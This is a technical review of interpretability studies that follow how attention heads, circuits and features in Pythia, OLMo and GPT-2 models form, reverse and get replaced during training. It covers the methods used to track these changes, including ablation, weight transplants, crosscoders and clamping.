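A single run could behave like this by chance, so Dahiya and Blondin repeated the measurement on nine more 160M models from PolyPythias, the multi-seed collection by van der Wal and colleagues. Three of these runs had a new random seed, three had only a new data order, and three had only new starting weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine. The lowest accuracy in each run ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%, with a mean of 27.7%. The dip also appeared with new names, new sentence templates and names two tokens long. On 34 hand-written sentences with varied syntax, the original 160M model preferred the correct name only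 once.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had already searched for the circuit behind this task at every checkpoint of Pythia models up to 2.8 billion weights. They defined the circuit as the smallest set of connections that reproduces at least 80% of the model's score. They say that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does the task poorly, are generally not meaningful. Dahiya and Blondin did not look for a complete circuit, and their interventions work when the model's score is at its lowest as well as at the end of training.

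### Locating the reversal

The simplest test is to replace the second "John" in the prompt with a third name. At the 160M floor, this raised accuracy from 30.9% to 50.4%. John's logit fell by 0.681 and Mary's rose by only 0.152, so the second mention had mostly been raising John's logit. The same edit raised the logit difference in all nine PolyPythias runs, by 1.076 on average. But the edit both removes the repetition and inserts a new name, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes.

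The next test changed the network's internal state instead of the text. The researchers ran the model on a matching sentence in which Alice gives the drink, took the residual stream at "Alice" in layers 3 to 5, and inserted it at the second "John". They also inserted random vectors of the same length as the originals, at this position and at three others. The table gives the change in logit difference.

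| Position and replacement | Floor | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", state from the matching sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John", random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John", random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary", random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| The token after the first "John", random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The effect changes sign only at the second mention, where disruption helps the model at the floor and ruins its performance at the end of training. The random vectors contain nothing about Alice or anyone else, yet they had almost the same effect, so the effect came mainly from losing the original state. The test therefore shows where the reversal happens, but not whether the state contained the name, the fact that the name is a repeat, or something else.

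The reversal is also less surprising than it looks from the numbers. If a second mention raises John's score early in training and lowers it later, anything that removes the second mention should help the model early and hurt it later. A researcher can use the result to decide where to look, but still has to explain the mechanism.

An earlier workshop version of the work, *Detection Without Suppression*, suggested that during the dip the model had detected the repeated name but had not yet learned to act on it. A linear classifier could tell from the state at the second mention whether the name was a repeat, with 99% accuracy. However, a classifier could already do this with about 89% accuracy in the untrained network. In the later paper, Dahiya and Blondin tested the idea directly by fitting a direction that separates repeated from non-repeated names and subtracting it from the state at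 the lowest point of the dip. If that direction had caused the wrong preference, accuracy would have risen. Instead, it fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. Subtracting control directions made little difference.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found a similar gap on other tasks. In Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion weights, classifiers could read the relevant variable from step 1,000 onwards. But pushing the activations along the classifier's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Xun deliberately used the simplest possible edit, at one layer, so a stronger method might find effects earlier.

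### The heads that copy the name

To find the components responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each of Pythia-160M's 144 heads, one at a time, and selected the 21 whose replacement shifted the model toward the correct name. Without changing this selection, they then tested all 21 together on names and templates they had not used to choose the heads.

They replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts in which no name repeats, because an output taken from another prompt could have brought in a rival name. This raised the logit difference at the floor by 0.804 at 160M, 0.285 at 410M and 0.381 at 1B, with every 95% interval above zero, so these heads harm the correct answer at that point. The gain at 410M was well short of the model's average deficit of 0.702, measured on other prompts, so the selected heads are probably not the whole cause. On a stricter score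 that also required Mary to gain on an unrelated third name, the improvement was clear only at 160M and 410M.

To check whether any heads that attend to names would have done as well, the researchers built 200 comparison sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention and output. The best of these gained 0.056, against 1.092 for the selected heads on the same prompts. The result was much less convincing in a 160M model that they had trained separately, where the best comparison set gained 0.316 and the selected set gained 0.319.

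The selected heads could do harm without copying anything. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the values these heads read at the first "John" (the content they take from that position) with values from a prompt that had a different name there. The text stayed the same, including the second "John". At 160M, John's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's rose by 2.257. The logits moved in the same directions at 410M and 1B, but by smaller amounts. If the heads only responded to repetition, this change should not have raised the substituted name's logit, so the result is good evidence that they copy the name's identity.

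The harm was temporary. Later in training, replacing these heads no longer gave a consistent benefit, and in the released 160M model they eventually became useful as a set. A researcher who studied only the finished model would have concluded that these heads support the right answer.

### Transplanting the head that suppresses the name

To study the recovery, the researchers worked backwards from the finished model. They ablated each head and chose the one whose removal hurt performance most, which in the 160M model is head 9 of layer 8. At the end of training, this head places 93% of its attention from the final word on the second "John" and lowers John's logit by about 6.22. When accuracy is lowest, it places 0.9% of its attention there and lowers the logit by 0.034. A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovers, the attention is 85% and the logit is lowered by 1.338.

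*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes such heads in GPT-2 and reports weaker examples in Pythia. According to Tigges and colleagues, these heads hurt performance on this task in the original GPT-2 circuit because they lower the correct name's score, but help in Pythia because they lower the score of the repeated name.

Ablating the head in the finished 160M model cuts the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131, but accuracy is still 77.7%, so other components clearly contribute too. The drop may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose the head with the largest drop.

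So far, the link between this head and the recovery is only one of timing, and much else changes between steps 2,000 and 3,000. Ablation at the floor can't help, because the head does almost nothing there. A transplant instead supplies the missing computation:

1. Take the head's query, key, value and output weights from the final checkpoint.
2. Write them into the same head at the floor, and leave every other weight alone.
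3. Run the early model normally, so that the transplanted head computes its output from the early model's own activations.
4. Compare the score with those of the unaltered early model and the finished model.

At 160M, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. As a share of the distance to the finished model's score, that is

(0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) = 1.602 / 4.543 = 35.3%

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
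|---|---|---|---|
| Step of the floor | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Logit difference at the floor | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| After the transplant | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| End of training | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
| Share of the gap closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy at the floor | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Gap closed by eight unrelated heads | −4.7% | 10.7% | 5.9% |

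The last row is a control for the possibility that late weights improve an early model whichever head they go into. The researchers transplanted eight heads chosen at random, excluding the suppressing head and the twenty heads that most strongly promote the correct name. Transplanting these eight had far less effect than transplanting the suppressing head alone. This rules out a general benefit from late weights, but it does not compare the suppressing head with a similar one.

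A second control was more closely matched. The researchers inserted the finished suppressing head's output directly, without its weights, and did the same with another head whose output had nearly the same size. At 160M, the suppressing head raised the logit difference by 0.583 and the other head raised it by 0.013. At 410M, the suppressing head raised it by 0.752 and the other head lowered it by 0.351. The suppressing head's gains are much smaller here than when its weights were transplanted, so the two methods do not estimate a single effect.

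The early head still had to learn what to compute, not just produce a stronger output, since multiplying its output by sixteen left accuracy at 36.3%. Heads other than the suppressing head also contribute to the recovery. In the 410M model, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9% to 88.1%.

In the finished model, the suppressing head relies on information that originates in the first MLP layer and reaches the head through other components. Since the transplanted head works at the floor, the early model must already supply enough of that information. The transplant does not show whether the original run would have recovered without the head.

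A failed transplant is harder to interpret. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) describes a model that improves suddenly while learning to fill in missing entries of a matrix. Copying its later attention weights into the model before the improvement left the error on the missing entries almost unchanged, at 0.2246 compared with 0.2236. Attention had little effect on the output at that stage, but it could still be important to the final solution, because the rest of the early network may not yet have been able to use what attention produced.

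The copying procedure may also be at fault, which a positive control can test. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) copied selected attention weights from a base model into its fine-tuned version. This barely changed how often the model gave way to a biasing cue, from 80% to between 81% and 82%. Copying fine-tuned weights into the base model did change its behaviour, so the procedure could at least produce an effect.

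Transplants can involve pieces much larger than a head. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) swapped blocks of layers between two versions of a 64-layer coding model that differed in how often they timed out. Eight middle layers accounted for about half of the difference.

### How far the account extends

The evidence for both harmful copying and later suppression comes from Pythia models with 160M, 410M and 1B parameters. In other settings, Dahiya and Blondin mostly tested whether an intervention that helps early in training hurts at the end.

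| Setting | What they replaced | Early effect | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | The second mention, in the text itself | +0.456 | −4.076 |
| Pythia-6.9B | The state at the second mention | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Pythia-12B | The state at the second mention | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| GPT-2, two runs | The first MLP layer's output | +1.123 and +1.472 | −4.081 and −4.607 |
| OLMo-1B | The state at the second mention | +0.045 | −5.137 |

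The interventions differ, so only the signs are comparable across rows. The GPT-2 runs come closest to the full account. Ablating the head that would later suppress the repeated name changed the logit difference by only about −0.002 in each run at step 1,500, but by −1.928 in one run and −1.506 in the other at the end of training. The suppressing head differed between runs, but the order of development was the same. The researchers did not test the GPT-2 runs for copying heads. OLMo's early effect is tiny, although its interval excludes zero.

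Anyone repeating the 2.8B test should first check that the checkpoint files contain different weights. Xun found that one widely used public copy of the Pythia-2.8B checkpoints has identical weights under different step labels, and a separate report put the affected range at steps 0 to 6,300.

The reversal also appears on the greater-than task. After "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", a model should favour endings above 23. In all three main Pythia models, replacing the state at the starting year's last two digits raised the score at step 1,000 but lowered it at the end of training. The 410M model was already right 55.3% of the time at step 1,000, so a state's role can reverse even when accuracy is not below chance. A similar test on subject–verb agreement found no reversal; the effect was small and positive throughout training. On a factual recall task with a competing answer,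 accuracy dipped to 8.3% before recovering to 91.7%, and a suppressing head became important only after the dip. Nobody has tested whether copying causes that dip.

### Why copying comes first

Checkpoint experiments can show that copying came before suppression, but not why. Dahiya and Blondin suggest two explanations. Suppression may be useless until the model starts to promote the repeated name, because before then there is nothing to suppress. Or the order may come from the data, for instance if copying a recent name helps much more often than avoiding it.

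Training itself may also favour repetition. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks. Within roughly 50 training steps on their main task, about 80% of output tokens matched the next one. The bias persisted even when the training data contained almost no repetition, and it also appeared early in the training of Pythia and OLMo. However, their models repeat one token over and over, which is different from fetching a name from earlier in a sentence.

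Dahiya and Blondin showed that data alone can produce the pattern in a tiny model. Each example had three symbols. The answer was the last symbol in 90% to 98% of examples, and the middle symbol in the rest, where the last symbol repeated the first. All ten runs had a below-chance dip, and nine had a reversal.

They also trained an eight-layer model on ordinary text mixed with name-task sentences. A dip appeared when these sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, but not at 30%. This fits the idea that the dip depends on how rare such examples are. However, at 30% the model was already above chance at the first checkpoint after the start, so a brief dip before then could have gone unnoticed.

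A data experiment on a Pythia-like model would vary how often the repeated name is the wrong continuation and measure when copying and suppression form in each run. Li and Sreedhar (2026) provide a good template in *Natural Ungrokking*. They trained models of 11.5 million weights on simple stories and changed "an" to "a" before vowels at increasing rates, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Accuracy on the rule fell from 96% through 67%, 49%, 29% and 13% to zero. If the data sets the order in which copying and suppression form, enough examples against copying should make suppression form earlier, perhaps before copying. If suppression depends on copying, it should not form first, however many examples are added. But Li and Sreedhar also found that when a model had learned and then lost a different rule, adding evidence for that rule did not bring it back. If adding examples failed to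 speed up suppression, that would therefore be only weak evidence that the data doesn't set the order.

The other experiment would weaken copying during training and measure what happens to suppression. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) describes a suitable method, which leaves out of the loss every token that an induction head could predict correctly. Models trained this way developed fewer and weaker induction heads. The project's website, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, describes 1B models trained with this method for 19,900 steps using Pythia's settings, alongside an ordinary model for comparison. That is well past step 1,000, where Pythia-1B has its floor.

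A researcher could run the name task on checkpoints from both kinds of training. However, the method keeps the first token of each repeated sequence in the loss, and a name that recurs in a new context is often such a token. The model might therefore still learn to copy names. The researcher would need to confirm that the copying heads had weakened before treating late or missing suppression as evidence that suppression depends on those heads.

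## Deciding whether a mechanism persists when its parts change

Suppose that ablating an attention head at step 5,000 ruins a model's performance on a task, but ablating the same head at the end of training makes no difference. Another head may have replaced it, the model may have found a different way to do the task, or the head may work exactly as before, with a backup head that now compensates when it is ablated. A plot of the head's effect against training steps looks the same in all three cases.

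### Same components, same function or same algorithm

To check whether the components are the same, a researcher finds the circuit separately at two checkpoints and compares the lists. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = |early ∩ late| / |early ∪ late|

If the early circuit contains heads A, B, C and D and the late one contains C, D, E and F, two of the six heads are in both circuits, so J is 0.33. J is also 0.33 if the early circuit contains only C and the late one contains C, D and E, although no head has left. Anyone reporting J therefore also needs to give the number of heads that left and the number that joined.

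A function is a job that a head does, such as copying a name. To follow a function, the researcher scores every head at every checkpoint for that job, usually by where it attends and which tokens it promotes, and then ablates the high-scoring heads to test whether the model depends on them. The function persists if the model still depends on a head that does the job, even if it is a different head than before.

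An algorithm also includes how the functions connect. Two networks could contain the same kinds of heads but connect them differently, so the researcher needs path patching to test each connection separately. If the connections that mattered early in training still matter later, the algorithm has persisted.

### Stable links between changing heads

Tigges and colleagues applied all of these tests to Pythia, over its full 300 billion tokens of training. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and measured performance in models with up to 12 billion. They used the name task, greater-than, subject–verb agreement and a pronoun task, in which the model should prefer "he" to "she" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't".

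Corrupting each connection in turn at 154 checkpoints would have taken far too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if a connection carried activations from a corrupted prompt, such as one with the two names swapped. They ranked the connections by this estimate and defined the circuit as the smallest set of top-ranked connections that met their 80% criterion while all the others carried corrupted activations.

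Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), appeared around the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, while or just before the models improved on the name task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn these tasks sooner. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the heads were responsible for the new abilities. The heads' importance in the circuits supports this, but no one intervened on the heads while they were forming.

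Some attention heads in Pythia-160M changed function during training. Head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Performance stayed steady through both changes.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers first worked out how the finished Pythia-160M does the name task:

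1. Induction heads detect that a name has occurred before. In the larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, contribute as well.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. Name movers copy the correct name, and copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

At each checkpoint, they identified the heads for each step afresh and computed the importance of each link as a ratio:

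importance = effect of ablating these heads / effect of ablating everything that could supply the same input

For the link from S-inhibition heads to name movers, the ratio's denominator is the effect of ablating all the heads that come before the name movers. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not shift sharply when heads changed function, in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

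This is good evidence that the links outlasted the heads, since the ratios could have collapsed when a name mover dropped out. But a ratio of 50% means there could be other routes, which may have changed. The test also began only after every type of head had appeared, so it does not cover the earlier period when copying heads favour the wrong name. It covers one simple task in one model family, and Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, would show different trends.

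The lists of components were less stable than the links. In larger models, a circuit generally overlapped more, and more steadily, with its earlier versions, but the pronoun circuit still changed considerably late in training.

### What happens to retired induction heads

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the training of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token. Xu used 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a token A is followed by a token B, and A later appears again. A head passed the screen if its attention from the last A to B was at least 50 times a uniform baseline.

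Tracing the final heads backwards makes the circuit look settled earlier than it was, because it misses strong early heads that later dropped out. Xu found these by screening every head independently at each checkpoint. Around two-thirds of the final heads already passed the threshold within the first 2% of training, but the circuit at the first checkpoint where any head passed had a Jaccard overlap with the final circuit of 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. With other thresholds, from 30 to 100 times the baseline, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

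These values are far above chance, since two random sets of four heads from Pythia-1B's 128 would share only 0.125 heads on average. The values also reflect different kinds of change. In OLMo, heads joined the circuit and none left. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1, a drop much too large for the choice of threshold to explain.

A head can stop attending in the induction pattern and still affect the model's predictions, so Xu ablated groups of heads when the circuit formed and at the end of training. The table gives the change in accuracy on the random sequences, in percentage points.

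| Heads ablated | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: heads that lost the pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final circuit | Not given | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The Pythia heads that lost the pattern had all become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text. Induction no longer depended on them. One OLMoE head also became a sink, and ablating it at the end of training lowered performance by only 0.3 points. But OLMoE's two strongest early heads became duplicate-token heads, and ablating one of these alone still lowered performance by 3.1 points.

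Another OLMoE head had detected duplicates throughout training and never passed the induction screen. Ablating it lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads from the same layer. A list of heads with the induction pattern therefore omits some heads that the model's performance depends on. Xu treats duplicate detection as a step of the induction algorithm, but the basic circuit of a previous-token head and an induction head has no such step. These ablations did not trace paths, so they cannot show what the duplicate-token heads contribute. Some induction heads may instead become function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt.

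Xu concludes that the induction ability is stable while the heads behind it change. The accuracy figures fit this conclusion poorly. An ablation can remove ten points only if the model was getting at least 10% of the sequences right, and by the end of training the models got only about 4–5% right. On this test, then, the ability shrank, though the models still had some heads with the induction pattern. The low final accuracy also makes the effects of ablation late in training noisy, so Xu compared them with the effects for four to eight random sets of heads from the same layers. Each model had only one training run, and only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads.

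### Heads that help and then hurt

A head's effect can change in direction as well as size. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets. After "( [", for example, the correct closing bracket is "]". Their score is the logit difference between the correct closing bracket and a wrong one. The table gives the drop in this score when they set one head's output to zero, so a positive number means the head raised the score.

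| Head in layer 7 | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4 | 0.280 | −0.139 | 0.111 | −0.242 | −0.053 |
| Head 5 | −0.014 | 0.244 | 0.137 | −0.080 | −0.027 |
| Head 2 | −0.014 | 0.205 | 0.279 | 0.123 | 0.219 |

Head 4 helps at first and hurts at step 32,000. A researcher who recorded only the size of the effect would find the head about equally important at both points. The values have no error ranges, so the brief reversal at step 3,000 may be noise. Head 2's contribution is more consistent and is positive at every step in the table from 3,000 onwards.

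The head's effect can change sign even if the head itself doesn't change, because the same output can help or hurt depending on what the later layers do with it. A transplant of the head's weights between checkpoints, like the one Dahiya and Blondin used, could help separate a change in the head from a change in the network around it.

Ji and colleagues also searched for circuits at five checkpoints. Starting from a model with its components ablated, they restored components greedily until the model recovered 80% of its normal score. They needed 24 components at step 1,000, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at the end of training.

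Needing fewer components to reach 80% of each checkpoint's own score is better evidence that the contributions became more concentrated than that the other components stopped playing a role. A few strong components can reach that target while many weaker ones still contribute, so the smaller count does not show that the mechanism became simpler. A greedy search can also miss a smaller circuit.

Single ablations can be badly misleading here, as the first layer's eight heads show. Ji and colleagues added up the effects of ablating each head alone and compared the sum with the effect of ablating all eight together, on strings with four types of bracket.

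| Step | Sum of eight single ablations | Joint ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | −0.079 | 1.378 |
| 32,000 | 0.078 | 2.797 |
| 64,000 | 0.695 | 2.794 |
| 143,000 | 1.332 | 1.560 |

The effect of ablating these heads together nearly halved between steps 64,000 and 143,000. Ablating them one at a time would wrongly suggest that they became important late in training, because earlier the others compensated when one was removed, and by the end they did so much less.

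The measured effect also depends on what replaces the heads' outputs. On another set of strings, zeroing all eight heads in the finished model lowered the score by 1.78, but replacing their outputs with the average at each position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the effect of zeroing the heads together therefore came from output that did not depend on the particular string.

### Changing roles in factual recall

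A different way of counting components can show their number growing instead of shrinking. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo-7B recalls 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada. At each of 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, and in the final model, they traced the prediction back through the network and kept the components whose contributions exceeded a set size. The number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024.

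One study sorted attention heads by which words they contributed to. General heads contributed across the whole sentence, entity heads to the subject and the answer, relation heads to the answers for one kind of fact (such as capitals), and answer-specific heads to the answer for a single fact. From one checkpoint to the next, general heads had a 95% chance of keeping their role. Answer-specific heads had a 48% chance of keeping theirs, a 29% chance of becoming inactive, and a 21% chance of becoming relation heads.

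Some of this turnover probably comes from the definitions. A head counts as answer-specific if it contributes to the answer for just one fact, so a small change on one prompt can add or remove it. Hakimi and colleagues also stress that the answer-specific heads in the final model had a Jaccard overlap of just 0.2 with those in the previous checkpoint, but more than two-thirds of training separated the two, from 838 billion tokens to 2.7 trillion.

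The MLP layers looked much more stable than the heads, but the team treated each MLP layer as one component and used a threshold of 0.9 for its role, compared with 0.1 for heads. They warn that both choices may exaggerate the stability. Thousands of neurons could swap roles within a layer without changing the layer's classification.

The rise to 423 heads and the fall to 13 components in the bracket circuit are compatible because the two studies counted different things. Hakimi and colleagues counted every head that contributed enough to at least one of many facts, without testing whether each head was necessary. Ji and colleagues looked for a small set of components that was sufficient for one task.

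### Matching features across checkpoints

A researcher can at least find head 4 of layer 7 by its index at every checkpoint, but a direction in the residual stream has no such label. The direction that represents plural nouns at one checkpoint may represent nothing at the next. To find meaningful directions in a single model, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. If they train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, a feature's position in one list doesn't show where to find it in the others.

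A crosscoder learns a single list for several checkpoints. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the activations that the checkpoints compute for the same token in the same text. The crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

estimate of x_c = D_c f + d_c

Here f lists how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. All checkpoints share f, but each has its own matrix D_c, which holds one vector per feature. Training penalises errors in the estimates, and also penalises each feature's activity multiplied by the length of its vectors. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the second penalty shrinks its vector there almost to zero. The vector's length therefore indicates when the feature exists, and its angle shows whether the feature has rotated.

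Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded, but many others began to form around step 1,000. Most of these later features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Since 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that emerged at that step and was present at more than 60% of them all must have lasted almost to the end of training.

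The features persisted even though their directions changed. Their directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, and they kept rotating slowly afterwards. A researcher who applied a direction from the final model to an early checkpoint could wrongly conclude that the feature did not exist yet.

Ge and colleagues used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first in training. Features that mark the phrase after the noun, or the end of that phrase, came later, and the largest contributor shifted among three of these. Removing a few dozen top features disrupted performance on the tasks they tested, and keeping only a few dozen restored it, so the estimates identified features that the model used.

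Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, introduced a measure that dates a feature's causal importance. A feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is how much the model's preference for the correct answer would fall if the feature were zero. They estimate this with gradients as well. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is that checkpoint's share of the total:

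RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

In a comparison of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, a feature for the word "woman" had importance scores of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, so it mattered most early and partly recovered later. A feature for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it became important only after 4 billion tokens. By then, the model's accuracy on agreement had already levelled off above 90%. The model therefore kept changing how it handled agreement after its accuracy had stopped improving. More general grammatical features often replaced features for particular words.

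With three checkpoints, the measure gives only a rough date. It also uses absolute values, so a feature that helped early and hurt equally later would score the same at both points, hiding the kind of reversal that Ji and colleagues found. Because the score is a share, a feature can score 0.99 even if its effect is small. Bayazit and colleagues therefore analysed only features whose effect passed a minimum size.

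The crosscoder's training also determines what counts as one feature. If a feature for one plural noun widens to cover all plural nouns, the crosscoder may represent this as one feature that broadens or as two features, with the second replacing the first. Deciding whether a mechanism persists then requires deciding whether its features do.

### How far the findings conflict

The studies all found that components change after a model has learned a task. Xu's low overlap is consistent with the stable algorithm that Tigges and colleagues found, because the heads in their models changed too. Tigges and colleagues tested the links between heads on the name task, but nobody has run that test on Xu's induction heads. OLMoE's heads switched from induction to duplicate detection, and it is unclear whether the model's algorithm stayed the same.

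Some differences in timing also arise because studies describe mechanisms at different levels. Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, which is around step 1,000. Ge and colleagues found that induction features in Pythia-6.9B mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Both findings can be true if the heads form early and the model later develops more specific features that depend on them, but neither study tested this.

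Redundancy can make a circuit's components appear to turn over when the network has hardly changed. Suppose that heads P and Q can each do a job alone, and that their estimated effects are 1.01 and 1.00. A search for the smallest circuit selects P and leaves out Q. At the next checkpoint, the effects are 1.00 and 1.01, so the search selects Q instead. The Jaccard overlap between the two circuits is zero, although both heads do almost exactly what they did before.

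A researcher can estimate how much circuits vary because of the search itself by repeating it on a single checkpoint with different prompts. If the circuits from two searches of the same checkpoint overlap by only 0.6, an overlap of 0.5 between checkpoints is weak evidence of change. This check matters most for searches that use few prompts. Tigges and colleagues used 70 for the name task, so some of the fluctuation in those circuits may be noise. Xu's screen measures attention directly on 2,000 sequences, so its results should be easier to reproduce. A researcher can also keep only the early circuit's components active in the late model. If the model still does the task, the early circuit is still sufficient, even if a new search would return other components.

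For the head that mattered at step 5,000 but not at the end, these results suggest the following order of tests:

1. Compare what the head attends to and promotes at the two checkpoints. If this has not changed, ablate it in the final model together with other heads that do the same job. A large joint effect means that the head still has a role and that backups were hiding it.
2. If the head's behaviour has changed, search all the heads in the final model for its old function, and ablate those that have it. If performance falls, the function has moved.
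3. Use path patching to test whether the new heads receive and pass on information through the same links. If they do, the algorithm has survived the change of heads.
4. If no head has the old function but the model still does the task, search for a new circuit from scratch, since the model may now use a different algorithm.

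## Clamping part of a network throughout training

The ablations, patches and transplants described so far act on saved checkpoints. They can show what a head does at step 5,000, but not how the rest of the network would have learned if that head had worked from the start. To find that out, a researcher has to intervene while the network is learning:

1. Choose an activation, such as one head's attention pattern, and the value it should take on each training example.
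2. Train the network, replacing its own activation with the chosen value at every step.
3. Compute the loss and its gradients as usual. The gradients update the rest of the network, while the clamped value stays as it is.
4. Compare the loss curve with that of an ordinary run from the same starting weights.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues introduced this method, which they call clamping, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They took the idea from optogenetics, which switches neurons on and off with light. Most earlier attempts to alter learning added penalties to the loss, which discourage a structure without setting any activation directly.

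### A model with three interacting parts

The method rests on a simple explanation of sudden learning. Suppose a network's output is the product of three numbers, a, b and c, and the right answer is 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Training moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss, so a grows at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc) × bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, then bc is 0.01 and a grows at only about 0.01 per unit of time, even though almost all of the error remains. Increasing a barely reduces the error while b and c are small. Clamping b and c at 1 changes the rate to 1 − a, which starts at 0.9. Then a = 1 − 0.9e^(−t), so the error shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time, with no plateau.

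| Clamped at 1 | Starting growth rate of a | Time until abc reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| c | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| b and c | 0.90 | 0.6 |

With nothing clamped, the loss starts at 0.499 and is still 0.492 at time 5. It then falls to 0.40 at time 8 and 0.004 at time 10. Each number doubles in the first half of the run, even though the loss barely changes. As each number grows, the other two grow faster, and the loss drops suddenly near the end.

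The plateau gets longer with more parts. Near zero, raising two numbers together by a small amount ε lowers the loss by about ε², while raising three lowers it by only about ε³. For ε = 0.1, the reductions are about 0.01 and 0.001. The published model, which extends a two-part version by Jermyn and Shlegeris, uses vectors instead of single numbers but behaves the same way.

The model also shows how clamping differs from repeatedly testing checkpoints. At time 5 of the ordinary run, a is about 0.2, and setting b and c to 1 in that checkpoint gives a loss of 0.32. In a run with b and c clamped from the start, the loss at time 5 is about 0.00002. The checkpoint loss measures how far a had developed in the ordinary run, while the loss in the clamped run measures how fast a can learn when everything it depends on already works. A researcher who plotted the checkpoint loss over training would also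 see a plateau and a drop for a, and could wrongly conclude that a is hard to learn.

### Clamping an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation on two-layer, attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer. Each training sequence had two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The network had to give the matching image's label. In the main experiment, they used 50 characters and five labels and reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the network could not succeed by memorising which label went with which character.

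The network first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The trained network also handled new characters and new pairs of labels.

The researchers divided the work of the induction circuit into five computations. In a sequence such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the answer is 0, they are:

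1. attending to the previous token, in the first layer
2. copying that token's content into the current stream
3. reading the second-layer head's queries, keys and values from the right parts of the stream
4. matching the last A to the key at 0
5. copying 0 to the output

To keep the experiment simple, the researchers studied the circuit with only one second-layer head, which is enough to produce the plateau and the drop. They then clamped different combinations of computations.

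| Supplied by the clamp | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Computations 2 to 5 | Much like the ordinary run |
| The whole previous-token layer | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
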